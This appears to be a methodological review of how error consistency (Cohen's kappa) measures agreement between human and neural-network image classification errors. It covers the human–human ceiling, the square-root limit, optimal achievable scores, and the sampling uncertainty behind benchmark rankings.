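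Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet did not make more human-like errors on the conflict images or the edge pictures, where ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1 percent of the variation in κ. On silhouettes, κ rose with accuracy, which explained 25 percent of the variation. On ordinary photographs, κ fell as accuracy rose, but this result is weak because only two people had classified those photographs and errors were rare.

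Geirhos and colleagues then tested CORnet-S. Unlike the sixteen standard networks, it is recurrent, which means that signals pass through some of its layers repeatedly, somewhat like feedback in the brain. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour in primates. On the conflict images, the average κ was:

| Pair of observers | κ |
| --- | --- |
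| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had a lower κ with every person than any two people had with each other. Although the network is recurrent, its errors were no closer to human errors than those of ResNet-50 or even AlexNet.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies. But people and networks differed so much in accuracy that κ could hardly have been high. The table gives the average accuracies and the largest κ possible at those accuracies.

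| Image set | Images | People | Sixteen networks | Largest possible κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture–shape conflict | 1,280 | 77.5% | 18.0% | 0.12 |
| Edge pictures | 160 | 87.2% | 22.8% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75.4% | 45.1% | 0.42 |

A κ near 0 between networks and people was thus almost inevitable on the conflict images and the edge pictures. Even the most and least accurate of the ten people could have reached a κ of 0.42 with each other on the conflict images. The networks may have done better on silhouettes mainly because their accuracy there was closer to people's.

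ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible value of 0.12. It implies that the average person recognised about 90 percent of the conflict images that ResNet-50 got right, compared with 77.5 percent of all conflict images. The images whose shape the network could recognise were therefore clearly easier for people too, which is hard to see from a score of 0.068. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the edge data and also found that κ was low where accuracies were far apart. They attributed the low human–network scores at least partly to this gap in accuracy.

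Most networks named the texture where people named the shape. That is a real difference in behaviour, but it is already visible in the accuracy scores, so a low κ adds little. Another of the 2020 results has the same problem. Networks trained on stylised images had a higher κ with people on the conflict images, up to 0.195 for a network with a shape bias of 81.4 percent. But a network that names the shape more often also comes closer to human accuracy, which raises the largest κ it can reach.

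The finding about CORnet-S is more reliable. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each classified 18 percent of the conflict images correctly, so the same limit applied to both, and CORnet-S came no closer to it than ResNet-50 did.

Qian and colleagues also question the strong agreement between networks. They found that the networks' answers to the edge pictures were heavily biased towards certain categories, and traced this bias to the procedure that averages ImageNet's classes into sixteen answers. A shared bias can produce a high κ on its own. If two networks answer "clock" to all 160 pictures, both are right on the ten clocks and wrong on the other 150, so κ is 1 even though neither has used any information from the pictures.

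When Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a classifier fitted to the networks' internal features, the very high agreement between networks disappeared. They got similar results with a different set of images, for which they also had recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys. From these recordings, they decoded a "decision" for each image. The average κ was 0.23 between two networks, 0.22 between the two monkeys, and 0.13 between a network and a monkey.

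The fitted classifier, however, learns from labelled examples of the same kind of picture as those in the test. It therefore shows what a network's features could support, whereas the 2020 study measured the answers that networks gave without such training. If many networks label line drawings as the same few objects, that is a real similarity in their behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they find the same drawings hard.

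## Human agreement as a ceiling, and why models can exceed it

Two people who classify the same distorted pictures don't fail on exactly the same ones. On the model-vs-human benchmark, the average error consistency between two people is 0.43, whereas identical failures would give 1. Many researchers treat human–human agreement as the ceiling, the highest score a model could reach. Xu and colleagues, for example, call it "an empirical upper bound" on the agreement between models and people.

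The argument for this ceiling is based on why people disagree. Some errors are lapses, as when a participant blinks or clicks on the wrong icon. Some answers are guesses, and one person may guess right where another guesses wrong. People also differ in lasting ways, such as how much they know about dogs. A model receives only the picture, so it has no information about whether Anna blinked during picture 12 or Ben made a lucky guess at picture 30. This makes part of what people do unpredictable, so no model can reach a κ of 1 with them. On this argument, a model can't agree with people more than they agree with each other.

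A model can match a person's errors more closely than another person does. People sometimes blink or guess, and this unpredictability keeps the highest possible agreement with any one person below 1. Agreement between two people is lower still because both are unpredictable, whereas a standard network gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture.

### Annotators and brain scans

The idea of a human ceiling is older than this benchmark. Researchers often ask several people to label the same data, such as the mood of a text, and then measure how much they agree. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, surveys the agreement measures used in language research and recommends reporting confidence intervals and patterns of disagreement along with the score. Low agreement suggests that the labels are unreliable. Many researchers have also treated the level of agreement as a limit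 on how well any program that learns from those labels can perform.

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) has as its main hypothesis that agreement between human labellers sets an approximate upper limit on a classifier's performance. Its classifiers for Albanian and Spanish tweets were barely better than chance, but came very close to the agreement between the people who had labelled the tweets. This fits the hypothesis without proving it, because unreliable labels are also bad training data and would make a classifier do badly even if human agreement were not the limit. In all but one dataset, people agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's, so some of their disagreement came from stable personal habits, which a program could in principle learn.

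That seems to have happened in medicine. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) tested programs that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal, and found that the usual agreement between experts was not a ceiling on the TUAB dataset. One team had labelled that dataset, and a program can learn to copy one team's judgement. On another dataset, AutoTUAB, the programs only approached the top of the 82 to 88 percent range reported for experts.

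A model can copy a team's habits only if its training labels come from the same people who supply the test labels, and vision models don't normally learn from the participants in these experiments. But a model can exceed human agreement without such copying. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue against the ceiling in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

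Neuroscientists use a more careful version called the noise ceiling. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the expected score of the true model, given the noise in the data. In this method, researchers record each participant's brain activity for a set of pictures and list how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ. A model produces the same kind of list, and its score is the average correlation between its list and each participant's.

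Nobody knows the true model, so Nili and colleagues estimate a range for its score. For the upper end, they average everyone's lists and correlate the result with each person's list. This overestimates the score because the average includes that person's noise. For the lower end, they leave out one person at a time and correlate that person's list with the average of the others. This underestimates the score because an average of a few people's lists is still noisy. If the best model scores below the range, researchers should look for a better model. If it reaches the range but the range is low, they need better measurements.

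Neither end of the noise ceiling's range is the average agreement between pairs of people. Averaging across people cancels much of the noise, so a person's data usually match the group average better than they match any other individual's data. Researchers who use human–human agreement as the noise ceiling therefore set it too low.

Noise matters just as much when the data are answers instead of brain activity. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) compared people, monkeys and networks image by image, and all the networks they tested differed significantly from the primates. Each image's score rests on far fewer answers than a score for a whole category, so chance affects it more.

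### A model that agrees with people more than they do

An invented example shows how a model can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other. A test has 100 easy images and 100 hard ones. Each person has a 90 percent chance of getting each easy image right and a 40 percent chance of getting each hard one right, independently of how other people do. The model gets every easy image right and every hard image wrong.

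| Pair | Agreement on easy images | Agreement on hard images | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 82% | 52% | 0.67 | 0.545 | 0.27 |
| Model and a person | 90% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On an easy image, two people who are each right 90 percent of the time agree 82 percent of the time, because the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1. The model is always right on these images, so it agrees with a person 90 percent of the time. On both kinds of image, the model does what a person is most likely to do, and although it can't predict anyone's lapses or guesses, it adds none of its own.

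Lasting differences between people can also let a model exceed human agreement, even without randomness. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, imagine one person who gets everything right and another who gets everything wrong. A model that is right half the time agrees with each of them on half the images, although they never agree with each other. The model's advantage appears in raw agreement but not in κ, which is 0 for all three pairs because each pair includes someone who is always right or always wrong.

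The corrected example has 100 images in four groups of 25. Anna recognises the first and second groups, Ben recognises the first and third, and neither recognises the fourth. They match on 50 images, as many as expected by chance, so their κ is 0. A model that recognises only the first group matches each of them on 75 images and has a κ of 0.50 with both.

### The limit that does hold

A short calculation shows that there is still a limit. Let h be the probability that a person gets a particular image right. People are interchangeable if, for each image, h is the same for everyone, though it differs between images. They respond independently if one person's success on a given image doesn't change the probability of another's. The average of h over all images, a, is human accuracy, and the variance of h across images, V, measures how much the images differ in difficulty.

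Under these assumptions, the only thing two people's results have in common is the difficulty of the images, so their covariance is V. Each person's results have a variance of a(1 − a). The correlation between two people is therefore:

human–human correlation = V / (a(1 − a))

Because the two people are equally accurate, this is also their κ. In the example, h is always 0.25 above or below its average of 0.65, so V is 0.0625, and 0.0625 / 0.2275 gives the 0.27 in the table.

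Now replace one of the people with a model that has accuracy m. A person's luck is unrelated to anything the model does, so the model can only covary with h. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

covariance of model and person ≤ √(m(1 − m)) × √V

Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of the model's and the person's results gives the limit:

correlation of model and person ≤ √(V / (a(1 − a))) = √(human–human correlation)

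In the example, the limit is √0.27, or 0.52. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the general principle in 1904 when studying how unreliable measurements weaken correlations. If r is the human–human correlation, the noise in one person's results multiplies a correlation by √r. This factor applies twice when two people are compared, which gives r, but only once when a person is compared with a model that has no noise of its own, so the limit is √r.

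The limit applies to κ as well, because a positive κ never exceeds the correlation. Both measures divide the same covariance by a measure of spread:

κ = 2 × covariance / (m(1 − a) + a(1 − m))

correlation = 2 × covariance / (2√(m(1 − a) × a(1 − m)))

The first denominator is the sum of two numbers, and the second is twice their geometric mean, which is never larger than the sum. The denominators are equal only when the model and the person have the same accuracy. The invented model has a correlation of 0.52 with each person, exactly at the limit, but its κ is only 0.50 because its accuracy is 50 percent and people's is 65 percent.

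Most models could not reach the limit even in principle, because they are either right or wrong on each image and can't reproduce finer grades of difficulty. If h is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two people have a κ of 0.33 and the limit is 0.58. Such a model can reach a κ of at most 0.50, by being right on every image where h is above one half and wrong on the rest.

The benchmark's human–human agreement is 0.43, which puts the limit at roughly the square root of that, or about 0.66. The true limit could be lower, because the benchmark averages κ over many conditions, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. It could also be a little higher, because people differ in accuracy, which makes their κ slightly lower than their correlation. Either way, the limit is well above 0.43.

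### The best possible score on the benchmark

Wolff and colleagues took a more direct approach and calculated the best score that any set of answers could get with the people who took part. Trying out every possibility is hopeless, because 160 images allow 2¹⁶⁰ different sequences of right and wrong answers. They found a shortcut:

1. Fix the number of images that the imaginary model gets right, and therefore its accuracy. The denominator of κ is then a constant for each person.
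2. Give each image a weight that shows how much a right answer there would add to the average κ. The weight is high if many people got the image right.
3. Mark the images with the highest weights as right and the rest as wrong. No other choice with the same accuracy can score higher.
4. Repeat this for every possible number of right answers, from none to all, and keep the best result.

GPT-5 Pro, a language model, derived the formula for the weights from a description of the problem. Wolff and colleagues checked the formula and take no credit for it.

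A small example shows how the search works. Four people each recognise six of ten images. All four recognise three of the images, three recognise each of the next two, two recognise each of the next two, one recognises each of the next two, and nobody recognises the last. The average κ between the people is 0.31. The table shows the highest average κ a model can have with them.

| Images the model gets right | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
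| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best average κ with the four people | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0 |

The best model recognises only the five images that at least three people recognised. Each further image it recognises lowers its score, at first only slightly.

On the real benchmark, the highest possible κ is 0.674, for a model with 67 percent accuracy, which is below the human average of 72 percent. As accuracy rises towards 100 percent, the highest possible κ falls to 0, because a model that makes no errors can't share any with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated the whole curve between these points. They call it a Pareto frontier, meaning that a model on the curve can improve in accuracy or in κ only by getting worse at the other. To find it, they listed the possible combinations of κ and accuracy in each condition and discarded any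 that another combination matched or beat on both measures. They then combined the conditions one at a time, discarding inferior combinations after each step. The calculation took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer.

The model-vs-human benchmark rewards both accuracy and κ, so no model can get a perfect score on both. A leaderboard that adds the two together implicitly weights accuracy against κ, and models at different points on the frontier may be equally close to the best possible.

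Wolff and colleagues think that the trade-off isn't only arithmetic, because a machine that is more accurate than people is "bound to use features that humans do not use" and will therefore behave differently. This may often be true, but it doesn't have to be. For example, people might be able to recognise 80 percent of the images and never get the others right, but lapse on one in ten of the images they can recognise. Their accuracy would be 72 percent, and two of them would have a κ of 0.64. A model that recognised exactly the same images by the same features, but never lapsed, would have an accuracy of 80 percent and a κ of 0.78 with each person. It would agree with people more than they agree with each other, despite being more accurate. The arithmetic forces a trade-off only near the top of the accuracy scale.

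### An optimum fitted to its own test data

The score of 0.674 is the maximum for these participants, but a model that predicts people may be unable to reach it. The search uses the same responses it is scored on, so the best sequence also fits the participants' lapses and lucky guesses. In the extreme case where people toss a coin for every image, four participants would have an average κ with each other close to 0, and no model could predict a fifth person's tosses. The search would still find a sequence with an average κ of about 0.38 with the four, by following the majority of their tosses.

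Fitting has less effect in larger groups. For any n people whose average correlation with each other is r, the highest average correlation that a set of answers can have with them is:

√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

This holds whether people are interchangeable or not. With r = 0.43, it gives:

| Number of people | Highest possible average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
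| A very large population | 0.66 |

The last row is the square-root limit again, so the limit also applies to the average over a large population whose members differ. Most of the benchmark's image sets have only four participants, which is why the fitted optimum of 0.674 can be slightly above 0.66.

The upper end of the noise ceiling in neuroscience has the same weakness. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes it as the highest score any possible model could get on the data at hand. No model can beat that score, and even the true model is expected to fall below it. Neuroscientists deal with this by fitting the best model to all but one of the participants and testing it on the one left out. For four people with a pairwise correlation of 0.43, the procedures of Nili and colleagues would give a range from 0.55 to 0.76. The range for κ would be somewhat lower, because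 a model's answers are only right or wrong and so can't match a graded average exactly. Anyone with the benchmark data could check this by fitting Wolff and colleagues' sequence to three people and scoring it on the fourth.

### Matching a person and predicting people

Whether 0.43 is a sensible goal depends on what the model is for. If a researcher wants a model that agrees with people as much as another person does, human–human agreement is a target rather than a ceiling. A model with a κ of 0.55 would overshoot it, because the model would be more typical of people than any one person is. Another researcher may want to predict people's errors as well as possible, for example to find out which road signs drivers will misread in fog. A κ of 0.55 is then better than 0.43, and the relevant limit is the highest score a model could reach with new people.

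Even for the first purpose, reaching the human–human value doesn't show that a model behaves like a person. In the example with 200 images, two people had a κ of 0.27. A model that fails on 22.5 percent of the easy images and succeeds on 22.5 percent of the hard ones also has a κ of 0.27 with each person. But the model fails on the same easy images every time, while people recognise those images nine times out of ten. A person who misses an easy image has probably had a lapse and would probably get it right on another try.

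Showing people some images twice would help separate these cases. If people disagree with their own earlier answers as much as with other people's, their disagreements are mostly noise, and a model without noise should score well above human–human agreement. If people are much more consistent with themselves, they have stable differences, and a model could match one person well and another poorly. For this purpose, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann repeated a few images for each participant in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (2026).

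A model's misclassification agreement with a person can exceed the agreement between two people in the same way. Suppose everyone misclassifies two kinds of picture. People call the first kind a dog 60 percent of the time and a cat 40 percent of the time, and these percentages are reversed for the second kind. With equal numbers of both kinds, two people choose the same label 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, so their misclassification agreement is 0.04. A model that always chooses the more popular wrong label agrees with a person 60 percent of the time and scores 0.20.

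### How human agreement changes with difficulty

Human–human agreement also varies from one set of images to another, and the formula V / (a(1 − a)) explains much of the variation. It depends on how unequal the images are in difficulty, as well as on how hard they are on average. In all of these cases, people are right 70 percent of the time:

| Images | κ between two people |
| --- | --- |
| Every image has a 70% chance of success | 0 |
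| Half have a 95% chance and half have a 45% chance | 0.30 |
| 70% of the images always succeed and 30% never do | 1 |

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann also argue that error consistency only makes sense if a test contains both easy and difficult images. When internal noise alone decides whether people succeed, as in many experiments on detecting a faint signal of constant strength, there is no reason to expect them to fail on the same trials.

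Xu and colleagues measured how much people agreed with each other across their four regimes of difficulty. In the near-OOD regime, where accuracy drops moderately, κ was similar for all types of distortion. They suggest that a mild distortion mainly affects pictures that were already a little ambiguous, so everyone has trouble with the same ones. For high-pass filtering and reduced contrast, agreement rose slightly within this regime as accuracy fell. People also tended to make the same wrong choice, as if something in the distorted picture suggested it. In the far-OOD regime, κ fell for most distortions, and agreement on wrong labels fell faster. In the extreme-OOD regime, where people do no better than chance, κ was much lower still.

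Low contrast was an exception to the fall in the far-OOD regime, probably because it hides some objects but not others, so the images vary widely in difficulty.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people use different strategies at different levels of difficulty, with errors depending more on the picture when the distortion is mild and more on the person when it is strong. The fall in κ is weak evidence for this, because it could happen even if everyone kept using the same strategy. A strong distortion might make most of the pictures about equally hard, so that which ones each person recognises depends on chance. V would then shrink and κ would fall. Testing the same people twice on the same pictures would help here too, since errors should recur more consistently if they come from personal strategies than if they come from chance.

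Viewing time also affects agreement. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann showed people noisy and blurred pictures for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds and asked them to choose among eight categories. At 8.3 milliseconds people were guessing, and the κ between them was about 0. Agreement rose with viewing time and levelled off near 0.4, close to the value in the older benchmark. It might fall again with unlimited time. Wolff and colleagues expect that people would then make few errors, mostly from lapses of attention or motor slips, which follow no shared pattern.

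Some of the agreement may come from bad labels. If a photograph shows both a car and a boat but only "car" counts as correct, people who answer "boat" share an error that has little to do with their vision. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann looked at 788 undistorted photographs that at least one person had got wrong in the 2018 experiments, and judged at least 74 of them ambiguous. When they removed ambiguous images from the least distorted pictures in the 2021 data, the average κ between people fell from 0.43 to 0.40. This drop is small compared with the spread between pairs of people, so ambiguous labels explain little of the agreement. The human value still depends on which pictures are shown and for how long, so a new experiment needs to measure its own.

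### Dividing by the ceiling

Because human–human agreement varies so much, a κ of 0.2 could be a good result in one condition and a poor one in another. Some researchers therefore divide the model's score by the human one. Brain-Score does this for the error consistency in each condition, as Klein and colleagues describe. Xu and colleagues calculate an alignment ratio:

alignment ratio = model's average agreement with people / average agreement between people

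They measure agreement as the mean of error consistency and misclassification agreement. They calculate the ratio for one representative condition per distortion, then average the ratios within each regime.

Dividing a model's κ by the human value makes sense for comparing the model with a person under the same conditions, but 1 is not the highest possible ratio. In the example with 200 images, the model's κ of 0.50 would give a ratio of 1.8. On the whole benchmark, a model with a κ of 0.30 would reach 70 percent of the human value of 0.43, but only about 46 percent of the square-root limit of 0.66.

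When human–human agreement is close to zero, the ratio becomes erratic. Consider two models in two conditions:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ between people | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| κ of model X with people | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| κ of model Y with people | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Ratio for model X | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Ratio for model Y | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.95 |

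Model X has the higher average κ, but model Y has a much higher average ratio. The reversal comes from a difference of 0.04 in condition 2, where people hardly agree. The ratio is undefined when human–human agreement is exactly 0. If chance pushes that agreement slightly below 0, a model that agrees with people gets a negative ratio.

Xu and colleagues avoid the worst cases by excluding the extreme-OOD conditions, in which people are guessing. But κ between people can also be low when they aren't guessing, if the images are about equally hard, so excluding conditions by accuracy doesn't remove every small denominator. A safer method is to average the scores before dividing, so that a condition with little human agreement has little influence on the result. This gives 0.59 for model X and 0.48 for model Y.

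The ratio's denominator, human–human κ, also depends on which condition the researchers choose to represent each regime. Across all distortion levels, Xu and colleagues find that κ drops sharply in the far-OOD regime for uniform noise but more gradually for high-pass filtering. When they compare only one condition per regime, κ barely changes for uniform noise, while high-pass filtering shows one of the largest declines.

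### Is it an empirical upper bound?

Xu and colleagues' phrase is accurate if "empirical" means only that models have so far stayed below the human value. Human–human κ was higher than model–human κ for almost all of the 31 models they tested, although several came close to people on misclassification agreement under mild distortion. But they write of a bound on "achievable" agreement, which is a claim about models nobody has built yet, and neither their data nor the arithmetic supports it.

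Wolff and colleagues also call human–human agreement the benchmark's noise ceiling, although they calculate a maximum well above it in the same paper. They say that models can still improve, but would have to exceed the noise ceiling to do so. In Nili and colleagues' sense of the term, a model that reliably exceeded the ceiling would only show that the estimate of the ceiling was too low.

The evidence that models differ from people holds even though human agreement is not the maximum a model can score. A deterministic model that agreed with people only as much as they agree with each other would usually still differ from them systematically, so a model that scores lower is further from human behaviour than the ratio of its score to the human score suggests. Mistaking human agreement for the maximum would do more harm if models reached 0.43, because researchers would then stop looking for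 the remaining differences.

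## Sampling error in agreement scores and rankings

The human–human agreement of 0.43 and the model scores compared with it are estimates from a limited number of images. Another set of images with the same distortions would give different values, and the difference can be large because κ often depends on a handful of images.

Suppose two observers each get 152 of 160 images right, an accuracy of 95 percent. If their errors were unrelated, they would share 0.4 failures on average. The table shows how κ changes as the number of shared failures rises.

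| Images that both get wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

When two observers are each 95 percent accurate, each additional shared failure adds 0.13 to κ, compared with only 0.025 when they are each 50 percent accurate. This is because the denominator of κ, 1 minus chance agreement, is 0.095 at 95 percent accuracy but 0.5 at 50 percent. κ is similarly sensitive near 0 percent accuracy, where a few shared successes determine the result.

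Small samples can also bias κ downwards, because it is 0 whenever only one of the observers makes any errors. Someone with a true accuracy of 95 percent has a 36 percent chance of making no errors on 20 images. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, estimates of κ tended to fall below the true value when there were few trials and accuracies were extreme.

### Resampling one pair of observers

To measure this uncertainty, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that treats the images in the experiment as a stand-in for all the images that researchers could have used. For the person and the model whose κ was 0.29 on 160 images, it works like this:

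1. List the images, each with the person's result and the model's result.
2. Draw 160 images at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some images come up several times, and about 37 percent don't come up at all.
3. Calculate κ for the drawn images, using their own accuracies and chance agreement.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the values.

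The remaining range is the 95 percent confidence interval. One draw might contain 108 images that both the person and the model got right, 12 that both got wrong, 18 that only the person got right and 22 that only the model got right, which gives a κ of 0.22. Over many draws, the interval for this pair would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with anything from slight similarity to similarity as strong as that between two people.

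There are also formulas for the interval. The one Cohen published with κ in 1960 was wrong, and Cohen and two other statisticians corrected it in 1969. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues noted that influential publications were still using the wrong version. The bootstrap doesn't need a formula, and it also works for averages of many κ values, which benchmarks use as their scores.

### Testing against unrelated errors

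A significance test only checks whether a κ could have arisen by chance between observers whose errors are unrelated. In Klein and colleagues' version, a program first draws a plausible accuracy for each observer, because 120 correct answers out of 160 don't prove that the true accuracy is exactly 75 percent. It then simulates two independent observers with those accuracies and calculates their κ. The program repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated κ values further from 0 than the real one. For the pair with a κ of 0.29, the p-value would be below 0.001.

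In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues simulated about 88 million pairs of independent observers to find the range of agreement scores that chance alone would produce. For two equally accurate observers, 95 percent of the scores lie within about 0.15 of zero with 160 images, and within about 0.05 with 1,280.

When Klein and colleagues compared CLIP with individual participants on the model-vs-human benchmark, κ was significant in most conditions. Significance is easy to reach, since it requires only that CLIP and the participant tend to misclassify some of the same images. Even if all errors were unrelated, about two of the 46 conditions would be significant by chance for each participant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The test can't show that one model is more human-like than another, so it can't support a ranking.

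### How many images an experiment needs

The bootstrap needs data, so it can't help researchers who are still planning an experiment. For them, Klein and colleagues simulate the data with the copying model, in which the second observer copies some of the first one's results and otherwise answers independently. The researcher chooses the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, and a value of κ, from which the program works out the copying rate, q. Copying pulls the second observer's accuracy towards the first's, so the program has to compensate in the other answers:

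accuracy on answers not copied = (p₂ − q × p₁) / (1 − q)

The simulated model copies 27 percent of the person's results and gets 82 percent of the other images right, to match the example above, where the person and the model have accuracies of 75 and 80 percent. The program repeats this simulation many times and records how much κ varies. The researcher can then increase the number of images until the variation is small enough.

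With a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95 percent interval still spans about 0.2 at 400 trials. The gap between human–human and human–machine agreement in the 2021 benchmark is about the same size. A standard large-sample formula gives these approximate widths for two equally accurate observers with a κ of 0.5:

| Accuracy of both | 160 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
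| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many images. The value for 95 percent accuracy and 160 images is the least reliable because each observer makes only about eight errors.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. κ is easiest to interpret at 50 percent accuracy, but they suggest aiming for about 75 percent as a practical compromise. According to the table, this reduces precision very little. Going from 75 to 95 percent doubles the width of the interval, which supports their upper limit of 90 percent.

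How researchers divide up the 1,000 trials also matters. Most people in the 2021 experiments did 1,120 or 1,280 trials, often split across seven or eight distortion strengths, with 160 images at each. That is too few for claims about a single strength, but the small sample does little harm to an average over all the strengths, because averaging eight noisy values of κ cancels much of the noise. The edge pictures and silhouettes have only 160 trials per person in total, yet each set counts as much towards a model's benchmark score as a set with 1,280.

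### From one pair to a ranking

To score a model, the model-vs-human benchmark averages κ over the people in each condition, then over the strengths of each distortion, and finally over the 17 image sets. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped this whole calculation in 10,000 rounds. Each round resampled the trials, recalculated every κ and repeated the averaging, giving every model a new score and rank.

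A model's final score, which averages its scores on 17 image sets, has much less sampling error than the scores on individual sets. If each set's score had a standard error of 0.04, the average would have a standard error of about 0.01. Klein and colleagues found that the uncertainty can be quite large on a single distortion, such as phase noise.

Even so, the 52 models' scores are too close together for the benchmark to separate them all. Geirhos and colleagues report κ scores between 0.222 and 0.252 for the models ranked second to twelfth, and adjacent models below first place differ by less than 0.01. Klein and colleagues found that every model's interval overlaps with those of the models ranked next to it.

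They also compared each resampled ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.88, which means that 94 percent of pairs keep their order and 6 percent swap, if there are no ties. Their own interpretation, an 88 percent chance that a pair keeps its order, is therefore too low. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 swap in a typical resample. Most pairs are far enough apart to keep their order, so the ranking can be used to separate good models from poor ones, but not to decide between models with adjacent ranks, such as the fifth and sixth.

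Two models may still be distinguishable when their intervals overlap. All the models classified the same images, and the benchmark compares them with the same people, so a lucky resample tends to raise many scores together. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which tested AI agents on 40 shared scenarios, dealt with the same problem by calculating the difference between two agents in every resample and reporting an interval for that difference. Suppose two vision models' scores each have a standard error of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.8 across resamples. Their separate intervals would overlap until the scores were about 0.04 apart, but the paired method could detect a difference of just over 0.012. It would probably still not separate models next to each other in the ranking, but it might well separate the second from the twelfth.

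Klein and colleagues also re-examined the ranking on Brain-Score, which uses the same human data. Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model. They knew each model's κ and the human accuracy in each condition, but these only narrow the model's accuracy to a range. If people are right 75 percent of the time and κ is 0.30, for example, the model's accuracy must lie between about 35 and 94 percent. They used the middle of each range. A CLIP-trained transformer came first, but any other model in the top ten could have been second.

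These intervals are approximate and may be too narrow. For each condition, the simulation generated a separate set of model answers for each person, but the benchmark compares a real model's single set of answers with everyone's. The comparisons therefore share some of the model's random error, and averaging over people removes less of that error than it does in the simulation.

Resampling trials also leaves out variation from sources such as training runs and the choice of distortions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which uses the bootstrap to compare ways of classifying texts, warns that its intervals don't cover differences between training runs. Klein and colleagues found that the 17 image sets rank the models in broadly similar ways, but only some of the rankings are very similar. A different mix of distortions could therefore change a model's rank by more than its interval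 suggests.

The main finding of 2021, that people agree with one another more than any of the 52 models agrees with them, still holds in the re-analysis. The best model's κ with people was 0.281, about 0.15 below the human–human value. This difference is many times the gap between models with adjacent ranks, and it is averaged over 17 image sets, so a few unusual images or one unusual participant can't explain it.

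### Uncertainty in the ceiling

The ceiling is also an estimate, and for most of the image sets it comes from only four people. Four people form six pairs, and one unusual participant affects three of them. Suppose three people have a κ of 0.50 with each other, and the fourth has a κ of 0.30 with each of them. The average is 0.40, but it would have been 0.50 if the fourth person had been like the others. A model with a κ of 0.25 would then reach 50 percent of the ceiling instead of 63 percent, assuming its own score stayed the same.

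Resampling images does not show how much the ceiling would change with other participants. Researchers could also resample people, but four people give only 35 different combinations. Many of these include the same person more than once, and researchers would have to leave out comparisons of a person with themselves, which always give a κ of 1. Testing more people would be much better. Ten people form 45 pairs, but an interval that treats these as 45 independent measurements would be too narrow, because the same ten people produced them all.

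A model's score divided by the ceiling is affected by sampling error in both values. For example, if a model has a κ of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.02, and the human–human κ is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.04, the ratio is 0.50. Its 95 percent interval would be 0.40 to 0.60 if the ceiling were known exactly, but is about 0.36 to 0.64 if both values have independent errors. In practice the errors are not independent, because a careless participant lowers both the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other. Researchers can allow for this by recalculating both values and their ratio in every resample.

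Dividing every model's final score by the same ceiling doesn't affect the models' ranking, however uncertain that ceiling is. But Brain-Score divides within each condition, so a human–human value that is too low gives its condition too much influence and can change the ranking.

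## How closely models match human errors, and what changes the match

Among the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2021, CLIP had the highest average error consistency (κ) with people, at 0.281, compared with 0.43 between two people. On the five image sets where people were still more accurate than the models, such as sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly. On the twelve where the best models had become more accurate than people, such as noise and rotation, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

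The sketches gave the most encouraging result. Most networks failed on the same drawings, whatever their design or training method, and people failed on different ones. But a few models trained on very large datasets, including CLIP and the SWSL networks, were the first the group had found that agreed with people more than with standard networks.

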